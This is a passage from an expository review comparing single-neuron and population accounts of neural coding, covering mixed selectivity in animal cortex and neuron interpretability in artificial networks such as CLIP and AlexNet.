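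Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, argues that neuroscientists focused on single neurons partly because of their tools. The Golgi stain showed them isolated cells, and the microelectrode let them record cells one at a time. Yuste compares this to trying to understand a film by looking at individual pixels. The anatomy of the cortex also fits the view that neurons work in groups, since a typical cortical cell probably connects, mostly weakly, with tens of thousands of others. Yuste infers that a single neuron in a mammal's brain is probably irrelevant to its circuit's overall function.

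That inference seems too strong, given some of the evidence Yuste cites. In experiments on monkeys and rodents, electrically stimulating a few neurons, or even one, changed the animal's behaviour. Such a neuron might still be dispensable if others can do the same job, but it is not irrelevant. Yuste also acknowledged in a letter later in 2015 that neuroscientists were still far from rigorously demonstrating any neural network model with causal experiments.

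In *Towards the neural population doctrine*, Saxena and Cunningham (2019) developed the strong claim into a research programme. They reviewed work on variability shared between neurons, decoding, changes in population activity over time, and artificial networks, and saw a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation.

Ebitz and Hayden (2021) are sympathetic to the population doctrine but think a new level of analysis need not replace the old one. (Their paper, *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, was published as *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*.) They also disagree with the view, which they trace to Saxena and Cunningham among others, that a population-level finding is interesting only if it exists at no other level. They ask whether anyone did predict such a finding from single neurons, even if someone could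 have.

One of Ebitz and Hayden's examples concerns the inferior temporal cortex, where the direction of the activity vector identifies the object in view. Another group also measured the vector's length and found that it predicted how well the object would be remembered later. The length reflects the activity of all the neurons, whatever each one is tuned to. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a researcher used to studying neurons one by one would have combined their activity this way. This is a good argument for thinking in terms of populations, but it doesn't show that the population is the fundamental unit.

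In a brain-computer interface, recorded brain activity controls a device such as a cursor, so experimenters can choose which activity patterns a subject has to produce. Activity normally stays within a limited part of the space of possible patterns, called the neural manifold. Sadtler and colleagues found in 2014 that patterns on the manifold were easier to learn than patterns off it. Tuning curves for individual neurons would not reveal this constraint because they don't show how the neurons vary together.

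The meaning of tuning is now in dispute even in the motor cortex, where the population vector was first described. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, note that neurons there correlate with many variables, from the path of the hand to muscle force, and that these correlations change over time. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) offers an alternative to tuning, in which the current pattern of activity helps determine the next one. Some of a cell's activity may therefore help produce the right sequence of patterns, and its correlation with direction could be a by-product. Ebitz and Hayden similarly point out that finding neurons whose firing tracks the speed of a movement does not explain how the brain produces a fast one.

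### What recording many neurons at once made visible

Georgopoulos and colleagues built their population by combining separate recordings of single cells. Averages are enough for that kind of analysis, and Ebitz and Hayden stress that population research doesn't always need simultaneous recordings. But averaging hides what happens on a particular trial, including whether neurons fluctuate together. For their 1988 estimate of precision, Georgopoulos and colleagues simulated each cell's fluctuations as if they were independent of the other cells'.

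Shared fluctuations can put a ceiling on the weak claim. Take N identically tuned neurons, each with noise of variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in any two of them. The variance of their average is

σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ]

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is only 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1σ², so a million such neurons are about as good as ten independent ones. Neurons with varied tuning can partly avoid this limit. Panzeri and colleagues explain that the pattern of the correlations matters more than their strength. Harmful correlations change the population's activity in the same way that a slightly different stimulus would. If noise makes the four cells in the reaching example fire as they would for a movement at 33 degrees, no readout of those cells can detect the error.

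Shared noise can also make an untuned neuron useful. Suppose neuron A fires 10 spikes for a leftward stimulus and 12 for a rightward one, while neuron B fires 10 for both. On each trial, shared noise adds or subtracts the same number of spikes, up to 5, in both neurons. Neuron A alone is unreliable, because a count of 11 could mean either direction. But A minus B is always 0 for left and 2 for right. A researcher who measured tuning curves one at a time would probably discard B as irrelevant. Ebitz and Hayden cite evidence from recordings that untuned neurons contribute to population codes, and cancelling shared noise is one way they could do so.

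Recording neurons simultaneously also let researchers measure attention on individual trials. In visual area V4, the position of the population's activity along one direction in activity space predicted how quickly and accurately an animal would detect a subtle change.

The scale of such work has grown greatly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* covers 279 brain areas in mice that turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. The laboratories recorded its roughly 75,000 well-isolated neurons over many sessions, typically about 200 at a time, since each probe yielded an average of 108 and most recordings used two probes. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, while fewer regions carried information about the stimulus. An animal may not need all of these regions, since in earlier studies silencing regions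 that seemed to be involved in a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

### The defence of single-neuron analysis

Vaccari and colleagues accept the population as the functional unit but insist that neurons are still the components that do the computing. *Mind Causality* argues this because a neuron turns perhaps 20,000 inputs into one stream of spikes, which it sends to perhaps 20,000 other neurons, so that stream has to contain whatever the neuron has computed.

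*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* calls for a return to the neuron doctrine. It argues that a pattern can have meaning only for something that receives the whole pattern at once, and that in the brain, neurons are the units that do this for complex patterns. A scientist can plot the state of a whole population, but each neuron receives only its own inputs. *Cellular computation and cognition* adds that single cells play a much larger part in computation and memory than standard network models assume.

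A population is also harder to delimit than a cell. MacLean and Hatsopoulos write that the size and extent of an encoding population remain unclear, except that it includes more than one neuron. In practice, the "population" in a study is usually whichever neurons the electrodes picked up. Ebitz and Hayden reply that such a sample gives a partial view of a larger pattern. That is reasonable, but the neurons in the sample are not interchangeable. Panzeri and colleagues report that a small subset often carries essentially all the information in a recorded population, and that averaging over random subsets can hide this. Finding the informative neurons therefore requires examining cells individually.

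These arguments are good evidence that neurons do the computing, but much weaker evidence that studying them separately is enough to understand it. A cell with 20,000 inputs is a readout of a population, so its firing is hard to understand without knowing the pattern of inputs it receives. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of population research, describes both the selectivity of individual neurons and the paths that whole populations trace through activity space.

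## Mixed selectivity

A list of what each neuron responds to would describe a brain area quite well if every neuron responded to one variable, or to several variables whose effects added up. The list fails when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, because then a label that fits a neuron in one situation is wrong in the next. Neurons that combine variables in this way are probably the best argument for the strong claim about populations, because they let a simple readout draw distinctions that it could not draw from any number of single-variable neurons.

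The idea met resistance at first. Tye and colleagues recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

### Three kinds of selectivity

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal one of two stimuli (S = 0 or 1) in one of two contexts (C = 0 or 1). There are four conditions, and a neuron's average firing rate in each is

r = a + bS + cC + dSC

Here a is the rate when both variables are 0, b is the effect of the stimulus, and c is the effect of the context. The last term is the interaction, which contributes only when S and C are both 1. In that case, d is the difference between the rate and a + b + c, which is what the rate would be if the two effects simply added.

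- A neuron with pure selectivity has d = 0 and only one of b and c different from zero.
- A neuron with linear mixed selectivity has d = 0, but both b and c differ from zero.
- A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity has a d other than zero.

If c and d are zero, stimulus 1 raises the firing rate of a neuron with a = 5 and b = 10 from 5 to 15 spikes per second in either context. If c is 4 and d is zero, the neuron fires more in context 1, but stimulus 1 still adds 10 spikes per second. If d is −10, stimulus 1 adds 10 spikes per second in context 0 and none in context 1, so the label "responds to stimulus 1" is correct only in context 0.

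Researchers fit formulas of this kind to recorded firing rates. They test whether b and c differ from zero, then whether adding the product SC improves predictions for trials they left out of the fit. The variables have to be statistically independent, because if stimulus 1 appeared only in context 1, nobody could tell whether the neuron was responding to the stimulus or the context.

A threshold is enough to produce nonlinear mixed selectivity. Suppose a neuron receives one unit of input when S is 1 and another when C is 1. With the ReLU function used in artificial networks and a bias of −1, its activity is max(0, S + C − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With a bias of 0, its activity is S + C, so the mixing is linear. Tye and colleagues note that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network, already had a layer of randomly connected units that mixed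 their inputs, and that Rosenblatt was probably the first to see why mixing was useful.

The classification depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity for the two forms, but pure selectivity for praise in general. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward but may have pure selectivity for the value of an action. Dimensionality does not have this problem, because it depends only on where the activity patterns lie and not on how the experimenter names the variables.

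### Two stimuli in two contexts

Tye and colleagues illustrate the advantage of nonlinear mixing with a mouse that has to decide whether an unfamiliar fruit is safe. The mouse first smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, and later finds one of the two fruits. A fruit that another mouse has eaten is probably safe, so the mouse should eat the fruit it finds only if that fruit matches the smell.

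The table shows the activity of two pure cells, one for the smell (C) and one for the fruit (S), and of three candidates for a third cell.

| Smell | Fruit | Eat? | C | S | Pure: 1 − S | Linear: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear: 1 − SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | Strawberry | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strawberry | Banana | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
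| Strawberry | Strawberry | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the pure cell as the third neuron, the four conditions are the corners of a flat rectangle in activity space. Using the linear cell instead tilts and slants the rectangle but keeps it flat. With the nonlinear cell, one corner moves out of the plane of the other three, and the four points form a tetrahedron.

There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to four conditions. A linear readout from the flat arrangement can implement 14 of them. Two of these give the same answer for every condition, eight single out one condition as the only yes or the only no, and four depend on the fruit alone or the smell alone. The readout cannot implement the other two, "eat if they match" and "eat if they differ". Logicians call the second rule "exclusive or" (XOR), because it is true when exactly one of the two variables is 1. The first rule gives the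 opposite answer in every condition.

The readout fails on these two because, without an interaction term, its weighted sums for the two matching conditions always add up to the same total as its sums for the two mismatches. If both matches are above the threshold, at least one mismatch must be too. Adding more pure or linear cells doesn't fix this, since none of them adds an interaction term.

Adding one nonlinear cell removes the obstacle. If the C cell and the S cell each have a weight of −1 and the nonlinear cell has a weight of −2, the weighted sum is −2 for both matches and −3 for both mismatches, so a threshold of −2.5 separates them. Other weights and thresholds can produce the other 15 sortings of the tetrahedron's four corners.

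The share of sortings that pure and linear cells allow falls quickly as variables are added. With two two-valued variables, they allow 14 of the 16 sortings. With three, there are 8 conditions and 256 sortings, and they allow 104. With four, they allow 1,882 out of 65,536, which is less than 3 per cent.

A population gains all the extra dimensions only if its neurons mix the variables in different ways. Kaufman and colleagues point out that if every neuron has the same nonlinear component, adding more neurons does not raise the dimensionality.

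An animal may not need high-dimensional activity to solve an XOR problem. As Tye and colleagues acknowledge, a network trained on one such task needs some nonlinear mixing, but a few cells that compute the exact combination may be enough. A diverse population is useful when the animal does not know in advance what it will have to do, because it can then learn a new rule by changing the weights of a readout without changing the activity patterns.

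Full mixing, however, requires many neurons. Twenty two-valued variables produce 2²⁰ conditions, and mixing them in every possible way would take about a million neurons. If the variables instead belong to two separate tasks with 10 each, 2,048 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain selects which variables to mix at any given moment. In their account, rhythmic electrical activity makes some groups of neurons easier to excite than others, and chemicals such as dopamine do something similar over longer periods. This part of their synthesis is more speculative than the part about geometry.

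### The monkey recordings

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues brought mixed selectivity to wide attention in 2013 with an analysis of recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made the recordings for earlier work. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In one task, the monkey then judged whether a second sequence was the same. In the other, it picked out the two objects from a display in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

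Many of the neurons' responses were hard to label. A cell might fire strongly for one object in one task but hardly distinguish the objects in the other task. An experimenter looking for clean tuning would tend to set such cells aside. The team asked what these cells contributed.

In the first test, the team removed the ordinary kind of selectivity by altering the data so that, for example, no neuron's average firing differed between the two tasks. A decoder could still identify the monkey's task from the population's activity, and the same held for the objects. Suppose a cell fires 12 spikes for object A and 4 for object B in the first task, and the reverse in the second. Its average is 8 in both tasks, so the task can't be decoded from that cell alone. But if the decoder can tell from other cells that the object was A, a count of 12 means the first task and a count of 4 means the second.

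The team then estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of yes-or-no sortings of the conditions that a linear readout could achieve. Because n conditions can be sorted in 2ⁿ ways, the team took the base-2 logarithm of that number as its estimate. The estimate for the prefrontal neurons reached the maximum of 24, which corresponds to about 16.8 million sortings. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity, it stayed below 8. Counting axes gives a similar limit. The task variable has two values and adds one axis, while each of the two positions in the sequence can hold four objects and adds three, so pure cells can span at most seven axes.

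On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, yet a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. The information seems to have been in the prefrontal cortex, but in an arrangement that supported fewer distinctions. This result matters because it connects an abstract property of neural activity to whether an animal performs the task correctly.

The high dimensionality came from many neurons that each responded to a different mixture. The team tested for and ruled out another possible source, a population of something like grandmother cells, in which each neuron responds to one of the 24 conditions and no other. Such a population could also have produced the high dimensionality, because a readout could assign any answer to any condition by choosing the weights one at a time.

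The evidence has limits. The team recorded the 237 neurons over many sessions but pooled them as if they had been active together, which leaves out any noise they shared. The team also resampled these neurons to simulate larger populations, which assumes that unrecorded neurons are about as diverse as the recorded ones. The link between lower dimensionality and mistakes is only a correlation, and a lapse of attention might cause both.

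### Exclusive or in a virtual maze

A more recent experiment used a task whose solution is an exclusive or. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run on a treadmill through a virtual corridor. The walls at the start were either black or white. After about 1.2 seconds without this cue, the mouse saw a junction with black walls on one side and white walls on the other. It received a reward for turning towards the colour it had seen at the start, so the correct turn depended on the combination of the remembered colour and the layout of the junction. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

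The team recorded neurons with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent signal rises when a cell fires. Many cells that responded to both cues were active mainly for one of the four combinations of colour and layout, about six times as active as for the others. They also measured how much the layout's effect on each cell depended on the remembered colour, on a scale from 0 (purely additive effects) to 1. The mixed cells averaged 0.59, compared with about 0.2 for shuffled data.

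These cells were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation and spatial memory. There, the information each cell carried about the exclusive or, which determined the correct turn, was 86 per cent lower on error trials than on correct ones. If the cells had simply tracked the mouse's upcoming turn, their activity would have indicated the wrong side on error trials, and the measure would have become negative instead of falling almost to zero.

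Fading memory is part of the explanation, since the retrosplenial cells also carried less information about the first colour just before an error. But when Kira and colleagues compared trials in which the cells carried the same amount of information about that colour, the exclusive-or signal was still weaker on error trials. The mice appear to have erred partly because they forgot the colour and partly because they failed to combine it with what they saw.

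In principle, a nonlinear decoder can also work out the correct turn from pure cells, by combining cells that encode the colour with cells that encode the layout. In V1 and the medial part of the parietal cortex, pure cells outnumbered mixed cells, but the mixed cells as a population carried more information about the correct turn, and only their information dropped significantly on error trials.

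Two further experiments strengthen the evidence from recordings in trained animals. Kira and colleagues let untrained mice run through the same maze with the same cues, but rewarded them at the end of the corridor whatever they did. Mixed cells were much rarer in these mice and averaged only 0.27 on the nonlinearity scale. The mixing in trained mice is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of how the visual system reacts to two cues in a row. In the second experiment, the team used light to silence a wide area of retrosplenial cortex, and performance fell to 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

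The silencing shows that the mice needed the region, but not that they needed its mixed cells, because the light suppressed every kind of cell there. In 2022, Kaufman and colleagues had already criticized the lack of causal tests of nonlinear mixing. An experiment could provide such a test by removing the interaction terms and leaving the rest of the activity intact, but it would have to change the activity of particular cells in particular combinations of conditions.

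### Do mixed neurons fall into categories?

Neurons with mixed selectivity may fall into a few types, each responding to its own mixture of variables, or the mixtures may vary from cell to cell without any grouping. If there are types, researchers can go back to labelling neurons, but each label has to list several variables.

To find out, researchers describe each neuron by a list of numbers, such as the coefficients b and c for every variable in the task, and plot the neuron as a point in a space with one axis for each number. Types appear as clusters of points. A common test is to measure how closely each neuron's direction from the origin matches those of its nearest neighbours, and compare the result with what random directions would give.

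Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, introduced tests of this kind for neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions using sight and hearing. They found no distinct types of neuron, and the variables and response time courses seemed to be distributed at random among the neurons. They interpreted this to mean that the same population serves different purposes at different moments, depending on how other brain areas read its activity.

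Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in judging rewards, in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019). They trained rats on a task that combined uncertain perception with rewards of different sizes. Clustering revealed distinct groups of neurons, and each group's activity matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, carried one variable, the overall value of the option. This is important evidence for distinct neuron types because the team identified these cells by their wiring rather than by their activity.

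Other recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex support Hirokawa's side. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, found groups of neurons in monkeys for the value of each offer, the choice made and the value of the chosen option. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* also reports a small number of neuron types in the lateral part of the same region in rats. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that the researchers in the rat experiment also decoded the task variables from each cluster separately, and recovered every variable from every cluster. Neurons can evidently form types without each type representing a single variable. Kaufman and colleagues would like to see the same check on the clusters that Hirokawa's team found.

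Some of the disagreement may come from the use of different statistical tests. Hirokawa and colleagues used a modified version of the earlier test, which allows for some variables having stronger effects than others across the whole population. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the modified test requires stronger evidence to conclude that clusters exist, and the original requires stronger evidence to conclude that they don't. Each team used the version that was stricter on its own conclusion, which makes both findings harder to dismiss. Both tests also lose power quickly as the number of variables grows, so failing to find clusters in a task with many variables is weak evidence against them unless the researchers show that they could have detected them.

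The simplest way to reconcile these results is that the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex are organised differently. Comparing many areas in the same task would test this. Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues made such a comparison using brain-wide recordings of mice that turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus, with more than 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions. Neurons from different regions differed enough to form clusters across the cortex. Within a single region, clusters were rare and limited to primary sensory areas. In nearly every region, a linear readout could produce close to the maximum number of sortings.

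This suggests that neurons usually mix variables without falling into types, at least in mice. It does not settle the matter for the orbitofrontal cortex, because turning a wheel towards a visual stimulus requires much less weighing of confidence against reward than Hirokawa's task did. *Cognition and the single neuron* (Christensen, Ott and Kepecs, 2022) describes the two approaches to frontal cortex as successful "yet seemingly incompatible". Fusi is also an author of the 2013 monkey analysis, the review by Kaufman and colleagues and the synthesis by Tye and colleagues, so these works are not fully independent of each other. Kira and colleagues provide independent support for nonlinear mixing, as does *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (Zhou, Rosen and colleagues, 2021). Zhou's team trained monkeys to judge whether two stimuli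 belonged to the same category, and found more nonlinear integration of the visible and the remembered stimulus in the prefrontal cortex than in the lateral intraparietal area.

### The cost to generalisation

An animal that has learned to recognise a strawberry in one place should recognise it in another. Nonlinear mixing can make this harder.

Suppose a readout receives input from two cells in the earlier table, the pure fruit cell S and the nonlinear cell 1 − SC. It learns to detect strawberries only from occasions when the other mouse's breath smells of strawberry (C = 1). A banana then produces the activity pattern (0, 1) and a strawberry produces (1, 0), so weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0 work perfectly, giving sums of −1 for a banana and 1 for a strawberry. When the breath smells of banana, a strawberry produces (1, 1), and the readout misses it every time because the sum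 is 0, which does not pass the threshold.

Pure and linear cells do not cause this failure, because changing the fruit alters their activity pattern in the same way whatever the smell. A readout that works in one context therefore works in the other. Kaufman and colleagues compare such activity to what machine-learning researchers call disentangled representations, in which each variable has its own direction.

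Mixing can also make a population more sensitive to noise. Kaufman and colleagues explain that a modest change in firing may turn one pattern into another with a very different meaning, although the extra distance between patterns can help some kinds of readout. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma calculated that some common ways of mixing stimuli make a decoder much less accurate at recovering each stimulus.

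A representation can support both flexibility and generalisation to some degree. If d is small compared with b and c, the four conditions form a slightly bent rectangle. Readouts transfer well between contexts because the bend is small, and an exclusive-or readout is still possible because the shape is no longer flat. However, the matches and mismatches lie close together along the direction that separates them, so the exclusive-or readout needs many neurons or little noise.

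Silvia Bernardi, Stefano Fusi and colleagues reported activity of this intermediate kind in 2020. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of monkeys during a task in which the correct responses to a set of images changed without warning between two contexts. They then trained linear decoders on some of the conditions and tested them on others. Decoders for several variables generalised to conditions they had not been trained on. Linear decoders could still group the same conditions in many other ways.

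*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar combination in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in directing gaze and attention. Two monkeys did three tasks in the same session, two that required attending to a location and one that required remembering it. Some of the neural activity represented the location the same way in all three tasks, and some represented it differently depending on the task.

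Most of that analysis used multi-unit activity, which combines the spikes of several neurons. Merging pure cells can produce a signal that looks like a linear mixed cell, but not a nonlinear one, because adding responses that have no interaction term can't create one. If the combined signal shows nonlinear mixing, at least one of the cells has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

### Where pure selectivity remains common

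Tye and colleagues call mixed selectivity ubiquitous, and pure selectivity "more of an exception than the rule" in the cortex. They place most of the exceptions at the edges of the nervous system, where signals enter from the senses or leave for the muscles. Bipolar cells in the retina, for example, mainly relay signals faithfully from light-sensitive cells. Using separate cells for separate signals keeps interference low. Pure cells also use less energy than linear mixed cells that let a readout make the same distinctions, because firing rates cannot be negative.

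Tye and colleagues place the amygdala between the two extremes. Some of its neurons respond to good outcomes and others to bad ones, fairly independently of context, although the amygdala mixes some other variables. The medial entorhinal cortex, which helps animals navigate, also contains both pure and mixed cells. Kaufman and colleagues describe recordings there in which some neurons encoded only one of position, head direction and speed, while many others encoded two or all three. In the neighbouring hippocampus, researchers can still decode an animal's position after discarding all the cells that clearly encode it. This resembles the test proposed earlier for concept cells, and the result is what we would expect from a population code.

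Pure selectivity is common even in parts of the monkey prefrontal cortex, where the case for mixing began. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) trained two monkeys to judge whether a display of one, three or nine dots was followed by a display with the same number. A coloured cue then indicated whether to answer by releasing a bar or holding on to it, so the monkeys could not plan a movement while they were deciding. Of 691 neurons, 117 distinguished "same" from "different", and 68 of these (58 per cent) responded to none of the other variables. About a third of the neurons that responded to the first number responded only to that. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, around 85 per cent of the cells that carried information about the correct turn also carried information about one or both of the cues.

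The monkeys' "same" cells count as having pure selectivity because Viswanathan and colleagues included the decision as a variable. Whether two numbers are the same depends on their combination and can't be worked out by adding the separate effects of each number, just as a match between fruit and smell can't. If the analysis had included only the two numbers, the same 68 neurons would have counted as having nonlinear mixed selectivity.

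## Interpretable neurons and polysemantic neurons in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers began with much the same approach as Hubel and Wiesel. They picked a neuron, looked for whatever activated it most, and named the neuron after that. They could run a network on as many inputs as they liked, so they could test the approach far more thoroughly than anyone could in a brain. Some of the neurons had very clear meanings. But doubts about the approach are older than its most famous results, and some people contributed to both.

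### How to label a neuron

The usual method is to run a network on a large set of inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate one neuron, and look at the top of the list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here x ranges over images the network did not see in training, φ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x, and eᵢ is the direction with a weight of 1 on neuron i and 0 on all others. The angle brackets stand for projection, so x′ is the image that activates neuron i most. In practice, a researcher looks at the top ten or so images and tries to name what they share.

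The formula works equally well with any other direction in place of eᵢ. Suppose three images produce activities of (3, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2) in two neurons. The first image ranks highest for the first neuron, but the second ranks highest for the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a projection of 3.8 compared with 2.6 and 2.8 for the others. Researchers can therefore check whether the top images for neurons have more in common than the top images for random directions.

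Researchers can also synthesise an input by changing the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron more active, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. Real images show what the neuron responds to in practice, and may reveal a second kind of input that the synthetic image missed.

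Olah's team also tested some neurons much more strictly. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that seem to detect curves. The team showed them artificial curves at many orientations, and rotated real images until one detector became inactive and the next became active. They worked out from the weights how the network builds the detectors, then made new ones by setting the weights by hand. The new detectors behaved much like the originals. Few labelled neurons are supported by evidence this good. Several of these tests come from visual neuroscience, although neuroscientists cannot rebuild a V1 neuron to check a theory about it.

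### Neurons with clear meanings

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they used the units to classify reviews as positive or negative, they noticed that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096.

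The team then fixed the unit's value while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were favourable when the value was 1 and mostly unfavourable when it was −1. This shows that the network uses the unit, which accurate classification alone would not show. But this is one unit in a network trained only on reviews, where the writer's opinion matters a great deal. A network trained on all kinds of text may not have a separate unit for sentiment.

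In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured all the neurons in a layer instead of reporting individual examples. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to objects. The networks they studied apply each neuron at every position in an image, so they could highlight the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then scored how well these places matched a concept's marked pixels by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. If a neuron highlights 100 pixels, lamps occupy 200, and the two regions share 60, the score is 60/240, or 0.25.

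A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its overlap score was above 0.04. This threshold is low for regions of similar size, since two regions of 125 pixels that share only 10 would pass. But a neuron that highlights 0.5 per cent of all pixels can score at most about 0.05 for a concept that covers 10 per cent of them. Human raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. For those neurons, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people.

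Bau's team compared its procedure to how neuroscientists study biological neurons, and cited the 2005 recordings from epilepsy patients. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) took the comparison much further in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. One neuron in the part of CLIP that processes images responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in comics, and to pictures of the word "spider". This neuron closely resembles the human concept cell for Halle Berry. By contrast, a face neuron in an older image network had responded to photographs but not significantly to drawings or text.

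The team sampled 50 neurons from one layer and judged 38 of them interpretable. Another nine responded to several recognisable but unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the remaining three. For one neuron that responded to Donald Trump, they also labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly (by over 30 standard deviations) were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

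Because of such associations, Goh and colleagues declined to call these grandmother neurons, much as Quian Quiroga's team had declined in 2005. They also worried that the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into them. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. It has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, for example, but it has one for *Friends* that responds to her. The human Aniston cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, so it may be more like CLIP's *Friends* neuron than its name suggests.

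OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement that accompanied the research, describes a "finance" neuron in CLIP that responded both to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". By activating it, the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. This is good evidence for the label, because the label helped them cause a specific mistake. The announcement also acknowledges that such labels leave some things out. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated form.

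### Are neurons better than random directions?

Szegedy and colleagues had raised this possibility eight years earlier. They collected the images that most activated single neurons in AlexNet and in a network for handwritten digits, then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for a random direction seemed to have just as much in common as those for a single neuron. One direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that the meaning lay in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote this paper and, four years later, the one about the sentiment neuron.

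The evidence consisted of rows of pictures for the reader to inspect. Bau and colleagues tested whether random directions are as interpretable as neurons by counting the concepts that each set detected. They took the AlexNet layer with 256 neurons and rotated its axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the neurons. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it and produce exactly the same output. After the rotation, the number of different concepts that at least one axis detected fell by 80 per cent. It would have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as neurons. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant loss in both networks it tested.

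The two results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy's team asked whether the top images had anything in common, and people are good at finding similarities. Bau's team asked whether an axis matched a concept from a fixed list, pixel by pixel, and such a match is much less likely to occur by chance. The Bau result also fits the idea that ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis.

But doing better than random directions is weak evidence that single neurons represent concepts. Suppose that a network represents dogs along a direction that mixes five neurons equally. Each of the five has a projection of about 0.45 on that direction, while a random direction in a 256-dimensional space typically has a projection of about 0.06. The neurons would do much better than random directions, even though none of them is the dog direction. Bau and colleagues themselves expected that concepts would in many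 cases match combinations of several neurons, as earlier researchers had found.

### Deleting the selective neurons

A neuron can have a clear label without mattering much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

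Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class of image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. The team deleted neurons one at a time by fixing their activity at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

The selective neurons were no more important than the others. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so deleting selective neurons tended to do less harm, although almost all of this effect came from the early layers. The team also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual directions than networks that had learned real patterns. They warned that methods based on highly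 selective neurons might be misleading.

These doubts came partly from neuroscience. Ari Morcos had previously studied population activity in the cortex, and the paper cites the 2013 monkey analysis and work by Raposo and colleagues as consistent with its findings.

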